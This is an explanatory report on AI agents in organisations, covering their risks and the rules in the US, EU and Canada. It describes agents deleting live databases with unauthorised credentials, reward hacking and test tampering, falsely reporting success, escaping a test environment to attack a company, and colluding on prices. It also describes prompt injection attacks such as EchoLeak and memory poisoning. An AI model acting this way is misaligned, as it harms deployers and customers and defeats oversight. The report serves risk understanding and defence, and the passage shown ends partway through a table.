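# AI agents in organisations: their risks, and the rules in the United States, the European Union and Canada

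## What an AI agent is and who answers for it

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces text. It becomes part of an agent once engineers connect it to other software, such as a mailbox, a payment system or a company's database. An agent can send a refund email and pay the refund, whereas a model on its own can only draft the email. "Agentic AI" is the broader term for AI agents, including groups of agents that work together.

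AI agents came into wide public use in the second half of 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its Dots assistants in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to those paying $20 and to users in Europe, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's rival assistant, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

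Both companies also market to organisations. Meta announced a version for small businesses in *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026). OpenAI told customers in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. A firm on that plan may therefore have agents running before anyone there has decided to deploy one.

### The parts of an agent and the loop

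The model produces the text that determines each next step. Instructions set the goal and the rules, and the builder and the organisation using the agent write them in ordinary language. Memory holds what has happened so far. Some of it is in the text that the model receives during a task, and some is in an outside database that the agent can consult weeks later. Tools are the other programs that the agent can operate. Credentials are the passwords and access keys that let the agent use those programs. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports, for example, that Dots can sign in to websites with logins from ChatGPT's own password manager.

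Ordinary software connects these parts. It feeds text to the model and executes what the model returns. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four British regulators work together, uses the engineers' word for this software, "scaffolding". A tool call is an instruction from the model that makes other software act.

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a €64 kettle arrived cracked.

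1. The scaffolding joins the customer's message to the shop's instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns a tool call to look up the order.
2. The scaffolding runs the search with the shop's credentials and adds the result to the text: delivered nine days ago, paid by card, no earlier refunds. From this longer text the model produces a second call, an email asking the customer for a photograph.
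3. The photograph arrives and shows the crack. The model returns a call to refund €64. The scaffolding compares the sum with a €200 limit that the shop has set, finds it lower, and passes the call to the payment system, which sends back a confirmation number.
4. The model returns calls to email the customer and to add a note to the customer's record. Its next output contains no tool call, and the loop ends.

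No employee took part. The model only produced text, and software with the right credentials acted on that text to move the money. An organisation can put a check between these two steps, as the shop did with its €200 limit. It needs one because the model produces the same kind of text for a harmless search as for an irreversible payment.

The loop can also handle unexpected results. If the payment system had returned an error, the loop would have added the error message to the text, and the model might have called for a second attempt, a store credit or a member of staff, even though nobody had programmed those responses in advance. The customer may also use an agent, in which case two agents can settle a claim between them. One of OpenAI's examples for Dots is an assistant that detects a price drop on a television its user bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund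 request once the user approves.

### What sets an agent apart, and why definitions differ

A chatbot without tools produces only a draft, and a person decides whether to use it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, identifies this as the main difference in risk, because chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, while agents can cause it directly. A scoring model is narrower still. It calculates a number from the same fields every time, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and the lender's staff or a fixed rule acts on the result.

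Fixed automation can take actions, such as refunding every parcel that the courier marks as lost. A programmer wrote each step, so an auditor can read the code and list everything the script may do. No such list exists for an agent, and the nearest substitute is an inventory of its tools and credentials, which shows what it could reach.

These distinctions are less clear in actual products. Staufer and colleagues point to ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product that answers questions and operates websites in the same chat window, so users may not anticipate which request will trigger a real transaction. In the British regulators' view, a system that searches the web is an agent only if it uses what it finds to plan and carry out a task.

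The people who build, study and regulate AI agents do not agree on what the term means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", whereas Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires that the language model direct its own process and tool use. OpenAI's wording could therefore cover a well-made program that follows fixed steps, which Anthropic's definition excludes.

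Public bodies' definitions also differ. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, from the cyber security agencies of five countries, links agentic AI to large language models. The American agency CISA (2026) released the guidance on the same terms on 1 May. The British regulators' definition covers any technology that takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions, even a recommender system.

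Definitions of "agent" differ partly because computer scientists have used the word in incompatible ways since the 1970s, but more because people define it for different purposes. Staufer and colleagues wanted to survey general-purpose products, so they included only systems that could make at least three tool calls unaided, change things on a computer and adapt to loosely described tasks, and they left out agents confined to one domain. Their test would exclude an agent that handles only refunds, although anyone who has to supervise it would consider it an agent. The European Commission accepts in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the term has no legal definition, but holds that the Act's existing definitions cover agents anyway.

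### Three invented deployments

The refund agent is one of three invented examples that this report uses from here on. Each example involves an organisation that does business in the European Union, the United States and Canada.

| | Refund agent (online shop) | Recruitment-screening agent (large employer) | Coding agent (software company) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer refund requests and pay those that meet the shop's policy | Read applications, rank candidates, reject some and invite others to interview | Fix faults, test changes to code and release them to the live service |
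| Tools | Order database, payment system, customer email | Applicant database, email, interview calendar | Code repository, command line, cloud infrastructure |
| Data touched | Names, addresses, order histories, photographs, payment references | CVs, application answers, details that can reveal age, ethnic origin or disability | Source code, access keys, customer records in the live database |
| People affected | Customers | Job applicants | Engineers, and customers who depend on the service |
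| Worst plausible action | Pays false claims in bulk before anyone notices | Rejects qualified people in bulk on grounds linked to age, sex, race or disability | Deletes the live database and its backups |

The recruitment agent contains something like a scoring model, since it ranks people. It counts as an agent because it also sends the rejections.

### How far an agent acts alone

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed a five-level scale that grades an agent by the role left to its user. Staufer and colleagues then used the scale for the AI Agent Index. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the same five levels and traces such scales back to work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles.

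| Level | The person's role | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | A clerk handles the claim and asks for a summary of the order history |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over | The clerk judges the photograph while the agent checks the order |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent runs the claim and asks how generous to be with a loyal customer |
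| 4 | Approver: clears obstacles and approves actions marked in advance | The agent settles claims alone but waits for a clerk above €200 |
| 5 | Observer: watches the records and can only switch the agent off | The agent settles every claim, whatever the sum |

The shop runs its agent at level 4, but it could run the same model at any of the five levels. Feng and colleagues' main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They also separate autonomy from what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision and do little damage, while one with many tools may stop for approval at every turn. An organisation therefore has to choose and write down both when the agent must stop and what it can access.

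An agent's level can change between purchase and use. Staufer and colleagues found that on business platforms people typically build an agent at level 1 or 2, choosing its triggers and limits by hand. Once live, it often runs at levels 3 to 5, and a new email or a changed database entry can start it. On HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. A sales demonstration may therefore show buyers an agent running at a lower level than the one their customers will deal with.

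A single level can also mislead because an agent may have more autonomy in some actions than in others. Suppose a recruiter approves each interview invitation, but the recruitment agent sends rejections without anyone reviewing them. The agent works at level 4 for invitations and level 5 for rejections, and the rejected applicants are the ones with a grievance. It makes more sense to assign a level to each kind of action than to the agent as a whole.

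Readers of other documents should also check which autonomy scale is in use. The British regulators' scale runs from tool through assistant, operator and collaborator to autonomous actor, and these names describe the software. Their "operator" is an agent that completes a whole workflow once a person authorises it, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for the person, when the agent has the lowest level of autonomy. In March 2026 the regulators placed most working deployments at the assistant or operator stage.

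### Who supplies the agent and who uses it

Several businesses can be involved when an agent issues a refund. A model developer trains the model, and an agent builder adds the scaffolding, the tools and a screen for configuring them. An integrator, often a consultancy or an in-house team, connects the product to a particular organisation's systems. The organisation then uses the agent on its own customers, applicants or code. Nearly all the agents in the Index depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

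Companies in the chain may also hold one or both of two general roles, provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. If the shop rents its refund agent from a customer-service software firm, the firm is the provider and the shop is the deployer. Likewise, the vendor of the screening agent is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The software company built its own coding agent on a rented model, so it holds both roles. An integrator may hold neither, though one that sells the finished agent under its own brand looks more like a provider.

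Knowledge and control do not always match these roles. Staufer and colleagues describe the agent that a business creates on HubSpot's platform as a joint product, because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. After an error, each party can blame another, which regulators call the "many hands" problem. The British regulators suggest that model developers could build tools for monitoring, logging and emergency shutdown, the firms that turn models into products could adapt them to particular risks, and deployers could oversee the agent in operation and report what goes wrong. The suggestion is sensible but not binding, and platforms already pass some tasks to their customers. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms generally leave it to customers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

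### The starting point for legal responsibility

Regulators largely agree that an organisation that hands a task to an agent keeps the legal duties that come with the task. The British regulators, who put it most plainly, write that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". ICAEW's *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026), written for chartered accountants, reaches the same conclusion about firms that deploy agents.

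Britain is outside the scope of this report, but the same reasoning applies in the three jurisdictions it covers. The European Commission applies the AI Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models to agents, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. In the United States, FINRA, which supervises brokerage firms, attached a reminder to its *Types of AI Agents* that its rules are meant to be technology-neutral, and that they and the securities laws continue to apply when firms use generative AI or similar technologies. In Canada, a tribunal in 2024 rejected an airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

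These positions stop an organisation from blaming its agent to escape existing duties, without creating new ones. Software cannot own property, pay a fine or appear in court, so no one could enforce a duty that passed to it. The shop is therefore responsible to a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses, even if the fault lies in a model the shop cannot examine. Whether the shop can recover the cost from its supplier depends largely on their contract.

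## How agents cause harm without an attacker

An agent can cause harm even when nobody intends it. In the cases below, the agent was doing an ordinary task for its own user, and the harm came from how it did the task. No outsider was involved, unlike in attacks on agents, which often use prompt injection (planting text that an agent will read and follow).

### Small errors over many steps

The more steps a task has, the more chances an agent has to go wrong. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failed step ruins the task. The agent then completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right would complete a 50-step task about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). At 99.9% per step, it would complete the task about 95% of the time.

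The refund for the cracked kettle took five tool calls. If an agent gets each call right 99% of the time, it would get all five right about 95% of the time. A coding agent may need 200 steps for one repair, and at the same reliability it would have only about a 13% chance of finishing without an error.

Real agents differ from this model in two ways. First, they can correct mistakes, for instance when a test fails or a payment system returns an error message. If an agent is 99% reliable at each step and corrects half its errors, its effective reliability is 99.5% per step, and its success rate over 50 steps rises to about 78%. But the agent needs some sign that it has made a mistake. If the refund agent pays €640 instead of €64 and the shop has set no limit, the payment system returns the same kind of confirmation number as it would for the correct sum.

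Errors can also cluster. A coding agent might make no mistakes on nine tasks in ten, but get 10% of its steps wrong on the rest because they involve an unfamiliar programming language. It would still average 99% accuracy per step, and would complete about 90% of its 50-step tasks. It would make as many errors in total as if they were spread evenly, but they would all fall in a tenth of the runs, about five per run. A refund agent with a similar weakness might mishandle nearly every claim written in Portuguese while its overall figures looked good.

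There is little evidence on which pattern prevails, and it is ageing. *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that agents' results on a set of software tasks fitted fairly well with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person, which supports the simple model. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that models made more mistakes when the text they received contained their own earlier mistakes, although models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this. An organisation would do better to measure how often its agent completes whole tasks than to estimate this by multiplying the success rates of single steps.

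### The PocketOS deletion

Correcting a mistake is no help if the action cannot be undone. PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments, lost its live database to a coding agent on Friday 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A cloud company called Railway hosted the data. The published accounts give this sequence:

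1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where PocketOS tries out changes before release. It ran into a credential mismatch, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026).
2. It did not stop to ask for help, but tried to solve the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage. To do so it used an access token that had nothing to do with the task and carried broad permissions.
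3. A single call to Railway's programming interface deleted the production database and all the volume-level backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, and Railway's interface did not ask for confirmation.
4. PocketOS and its customers faced an outage that most reports put at 30 hours.
5. On 27 April the company's founder, Jer Crane, announced that Railway had recovered the data.

Most of the first three steps rest on Crane's own account, so the AI Incident Database uses "reportedly" in its entry. The 30-hour figure also appears at the top of Crane's 25 April post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The recovery was announced two days later, so the disruption may have lasted longer than 30 hours.

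Reports differ on how much data was lost. Tom's Hardware described the data as restored "apparently in full", and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, cited both Crane and Railway as sources for the restoration. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary that mentions "significant data loss", which may describe the situation before the recovery.

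They also disagree about how the agent got access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to the live service. Crane says the agent came across a token meant for something else. If the Foundation is right, PocketOS knowingly took a risk that, by Crane's account, it did not know existed.

The written "confession" that the agent produced afterwards, which Crane's post also emphasises, is weak evidence of what went wrong. A model asked to explain an action generates a plausible explanation from the text in its context, and may have no record of what produced the action. A log of the tool calls would be far more useful.

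In a similar case in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his live database during a code freeze, against his explicit instruction to change nothing. At PocketOS, the problem was instead that the agent had a key it should not have been able to use. Replit's agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but a restoration worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate customers' test databases from their live ones. This account, too, comes largely from the customer's posts.

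Nine seconds is also too short for anyone to step in. Many small actions can also add up to harm before anyone reviews them. Suppose that at six in the evening the shop mistypes its 30-day returns period as 300 days, and the refund agent then pays 40 late claims an hour at an average of €60. By nine the next morning it has paid out €36,000, though no single refund has come near the €200 limit.

### Literal goals and unrequested actions

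Organisations usually give an agent a goal they can measure, but the measure is only a stand-in for what they want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of unit tests, short automatic checks that stand in for working code. Researchers call scoring well on such a measure by an unintended route "reward hacking". If the employer judged its recruitment agent by how quickly each application got a decision, the agent could improve its score by rejecting every application with a missing document. Rogero also suggests that models may cheat more severely when easier routes are closed. That would fit the PocketOS case, where the trouble began with a credential that did not work.

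An agent can also pursue the right goal and do more than anyone asked. In the largest known example, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person had ordered the attack. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

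Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, point out that agents with access to email and databases can expose sensitive information in response to a harmless request. For example, the screening agent might reveal one candidate's scores when another candidate asks about a rejection.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. Its software labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, and rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about an agent that worked, so the collection shows what kinds of trouble users report but not how often agents cause it.

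### How often agents cheat

Controlled tests can measure how often agents cheat. Gray Swan, a security company, launched a public tracker of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. Its test of reward hacking covers 20 models, and the tracker reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

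Three kinds of behaviour counted as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
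| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom of this table is too wide to be chance, so a deployer has good reason to ask a vendor which model its agent runs on. The developer's name is not enough, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Small differences are much weaker evidence. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so these results alone don't justify choosing it over Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

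A deployer cannot determine its own risk from the table. An average of 4% could come from a model that cheats occasionally in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. If the deployer's task resembles that one scenario, the average greatly understates the risk. The rate also counts a trivial shortcut the same as the loss of another team's work.

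Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the warnings became stricter, but in four models a warning increased it. An organisation that writes its own instructions for a rented model may therefore see a higher or lower rate than the one in the table.

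Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem and whether test results carry over to real use. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". An organisation can use the table to shortlist models, but it still has to test them on its own work.

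### False reports of success

A cheating agent does less harm if it reports what it did. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent converting software tests to a new format deleted a test it had failed to convert, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and then reported that the tests were converted. Other agents claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work when it had not.

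At a rate of two per cent, a software company that runs 500 sessions a week could expect about ten severe cases a week. Staff are also least likely to check these cases, because the report describes the work as finished.

Asking an agent what it did is not a reliable check. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated at least once and most did not admit it when asked. The share of attempts with cheating ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the results. That account also reports the Institute's cautions that reading the models' written reasoning did not expose every case and that cheating does not imply a humanlike intent to deceive. Regardless of intent, the shop still needs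 to compare the agent's statement that it paid a refund with the payment system's records.

### Errors passed between agents

Many organisations divide a task among several agents, and one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Suppose the employer uses one agent to extract facts from CVs, a second to rank candidates and a third to send the replies. The first reads "2016–2026" as six years of experience instead of ten. The second receives only the number six, with no sign that it might be wrong, and ranks the candidate below the threshold. The third sends a rejection. The last two agents worked correctly, so checking either of them alone would not reveal the fault.

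Bad behaviour can spread in a similar way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked on problems with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and some were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% of those agents cheated when the record was empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

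Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The instructions in some of these experiments practically invited cheating, so the percentages will not apply to a refund desk. The comparisons are more persuasive, because Vaid changed what the agents saw and measured the difference. They also give a second reason to doubt the assumption that errors are independent, because ten agents that share a record cannot be treated as ten separate chances of getting the right answer.

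### Pricing agents that learn not to compete

Agents can also harm people outside the organisation while doing what their owners asked. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which simple learning programs set prices against each other. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and to answer a rival's price cut with a temporary cut of their own before returning to high prices. They could communicate only through the prices themselves.

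Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with agents built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Two agents each set the price of one firm's product for 300 rounds. Before each round, an agent received its costs, both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes. It then set a new price and wrote new notes. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without mentioning collusion.

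The agents' prices settled above the level that competition would have produced. The researchers also compared two versions of the instructions. In one, they warned the agent against undermining profitability, and in the other, they reminded it that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were high with both versions, but higher with the first. In many of their notes, the agents wrote that they wanted to avoid price wars, and when the researchers planted such statements in the notes, the agents chose higher prices.

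Collusion is easier in a simulated market with two sellers and steady demand than in real markets, where shops face more rivals and less predictable conditions. But a study of German petrol stations offers some real-world evidence. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the online shop added a pricing agent, its customers could end up paying more even though its staff had written an innocent instruction about protecting margins and found nothing suspicious in the agent's records.

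### Are these just ordinary software failures?

The PocketOS accident was arguably a familiar kind. A token had more permissions than it needed, the live database could be reached from a test environment, and one command could delete the data and its backups. People make the same mistake without agents. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer described deleting the wrong production volume with the same command, in a help-forum thread titled *PostgresSQL Volume lost*. In a second thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the command took effect immediately and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the company's website.

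Large companies have such accidents too. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund worth $124 billion. The fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*, 2024).

This view explains why the damage at PocketOS was so large, and it points to remedies that engineers have known for decades, such as narrower permissions and separate backups. It explains less well why the agent issued the command. A fixed script that hit a credential mismatch would have stopped with an error message. The agent found a workaround, and organisations buy agents because they can do this. A token with excessive permissions that has sat unused in a file for a year therefore becomes more dangerous once an agent can read the file.

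Access failures don't explain the other cases either. The recruitment agent can reject the wrong people using only the permissions it should have, and a coding agent needs no permissions to claim it converted a test that it actually deleted. Two pricing agents can keep prices high just by setting prices, which is their job. Tighter permissions would limit the damage from an agent that goes beyond its task, but they offer little protection against one that does its task badly.

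## How attackers turn an organisation's agents against it

An outsider can harm an organisation through its agent without stealing a password. The agent already has credentials, and it reads text written by strangers, such as customers' messages, CVs and web pages. An attacker who puts the right instructions in that text may be able to make the agent misuse its access.

### Why a model may follow a stranger's instructions

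As in the kettle refund, the model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message in a single text. Developers mark which part is which and train models to give priority to the owner's part. This training makes the model much more likely to do so but does not guarantee it. With database software, a programmer can pass a customer's name in a slot that the software will never execute as a command. A language model has no such slot, because it has to interpret the customer's message to answer it, and a sentence that reads like an order can change what it does next.

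Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In a direct attack, someone with access to the agent, perhaps a legitimate user, types the misleading text. In an indirect attack, someone hides it in a source that the agent will consult, such as an email or a PDF, sometimes in a form that people cannot see. Attackers can use any format the agent can interpret, so the refund agent can be attacked through customers' photographs as well as their messages.

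Indirect injection is the harder kind to notice. McKerchar explains in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that the agent follows the planted instructions with its user's privileges, and that the user never sees the attack.

### EchoLeak

The best-known enterprise case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked about a related matter, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The instructions could then make Copilot put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would send out that address when it tried to load the image, without the employee having to click on anything.

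Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers, so EchoLeak is a demonstration rather than a known theft. The researchers got past Copilot's filter against injection. Copilot could leak data just by displaying an answer, without any power to pay, delete or send email. An organisation that lists the ways its agent can send information out therefore has to include features that people don't usually think of as communication.

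### How often injection works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan hosted. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, which covered tool use, coding and computer use. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to its user.

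Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2% of attempts, and some attacks worked against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both developers have since released much newer models, so a buyer in December 2026 should ask for current figures.

Even the lowest success rate leaves organisations at risk, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since small variations on a failed text tend to fail too. But an attacker who finds a text that works can use it on every organisation with a similar agent.

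### The rule of two

A planted instruction does serious damage only if the agent has access to something valuable and a way to act. The software developer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combined ability to read private data, process untrusted content and communicate externally. An agent with all three abilities can send private data to an attacker, as Copilot could.

The rule of two sets a limit based on this observation. It began with Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, programmers should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. The rule assumes that code will contain bugs and reduces the harm they can do. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019, but the AEPD dates it to 2021.

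Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapted the idea to agents. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the organisation must have another reliable way to validate them. The limit applies per session because a planted instruction stays in the agent's context once the agent reads it. Meta allows some changes to an agent's capabilities during a session. For instance, an agent might research a question on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

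The AEPD adopted the rule as a minimum for organisations in February 2026, and its version is stricter than Meta's in places. If an agent combines A and B, the authority says it should take no unsupervised automatic action that has an effect inside or outside the organisation. If it combines A and C, it should have no access to any personal data. The authority also counts a change to the agent's own long-term memory as an action, so an assistant that only reads and takes notes may have property C.

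This is guidance, not law, and the AEPD presents it as a starting point for security alone. An employer could follow the rule and still reject someone based on incomplete or biased information, which data protection law also addresses.

All three of the invented deployments break the rule as they stand:

| | A: untrusted input | B: sensitive access | C: power to act | One way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
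| Refund agent | Customers' messages and photographs | Order database, payment system | Pays refunds, sends email | A clerk approves each payment and email |
| Recruitment agent | CVs and application answers | Applicant database | Sends rejections and invitations | The agent ranks, and a recruiter decides and sends |
| Coding agent | Customers' fault reports, web pages, outside code | Access keys, live database | Changes and releases code | The agent reads only material that trusted staff wrote |

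The shop would lose most of the benefit of its refund agent if a clerk had to approve everything. Under Meta's version, it could try fixed checks instead. The payment system could refund only the original card and never more than the price of the order, and the email system could write only to the address on the order. These checks would stop a planted instruction from sending money to a stranger, although a dishonest customer might still get an undeserved refund. The AEPD's version requires human supervision here, so the shop's practice of paying claims below €200 automatically would not meet it.

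Stopping the recruitment agent from sending email would not protect its ranking. Hidden instructions in a CV could still move the applicant up the list, and a recruiter who looks only at the top ten would never learn who had been pushed out. Meta treats false information in an agent's answer as a lower-consequence outcome that the rule does not cover, but the consequence is significant for the applicant who loses a place in the top ten. The employer therefore needs a further safeguard, such as removing hidden text before the model receives a CV.

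Meta's examples include an internal coding agent with properties B and C. Its designers filter everything the agent reads according to who wrote it, and people review material wrongly blocked by the filter. The software company could copy this design, but its agent could then no longer work directly from a customer's fault report.

Such an agent could still delete a database by mistake. The PocketOS agent did so without any known text from an attacker, and the rule allows an agent with only B and C. Meta says the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and describes it as a supplement to least privilege.

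### Credentials, memory and connectors

The damage from a successful injection depends heavily on the agent's credentials. When the refund agent sends a payment request, the payment system checks the access key but cannot detect whose words led to the request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised, and advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting. The AEPD describes how one malicious instruction can spread from an employee's mailbox to customer records and project tools, because the agent uses that employee's permissions in all of them. A stolen or over-broad key, like the token in the PocketOS case, increases the damage.

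An attack can persist in an agent's memory after the conversation that started it. Suppose a customer's message leads the refund agent to save a note that an account has pre-approved returns. A month later, the agent retrieves the note and pays a false claim that contains nothing suspicious. Anyone who investigates only that day's messages will miss the cause. Attackers can achieve the same effect by planting a document in a collection that the agent consults. The AEPD recommends separating the memory used for different purposes and strictly limiting how long an agent keeps it.

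Plug-ins and connectors that link agents to other software also create risk. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A compromised connector can change the agent's behaviour or copy the data that passes through it. The security company OX Security confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public MCP servers and estimated that more than 200,000 were exposed, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post highly critical of Anthropic. These figures don't measure how many servers attackers have broken into. Anthropic told OX that the behaviour it had raised was an explicit part of the design.

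In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, gathered these problems into a list of ten. Hundreds of people contributed, and the expert reviewers included Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the American standards agency. The descriptions below draw on OWASP's release, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), and on TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The questions show how a deployer could use the list as a checklist.

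| Risk | What happens | Question for the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do | Which outsiders can write text that the agent reads? |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | What is the worst request each tool would accept? |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses, extends or leaks inherited access | Whose credentials does it hold, and when do they expire? |
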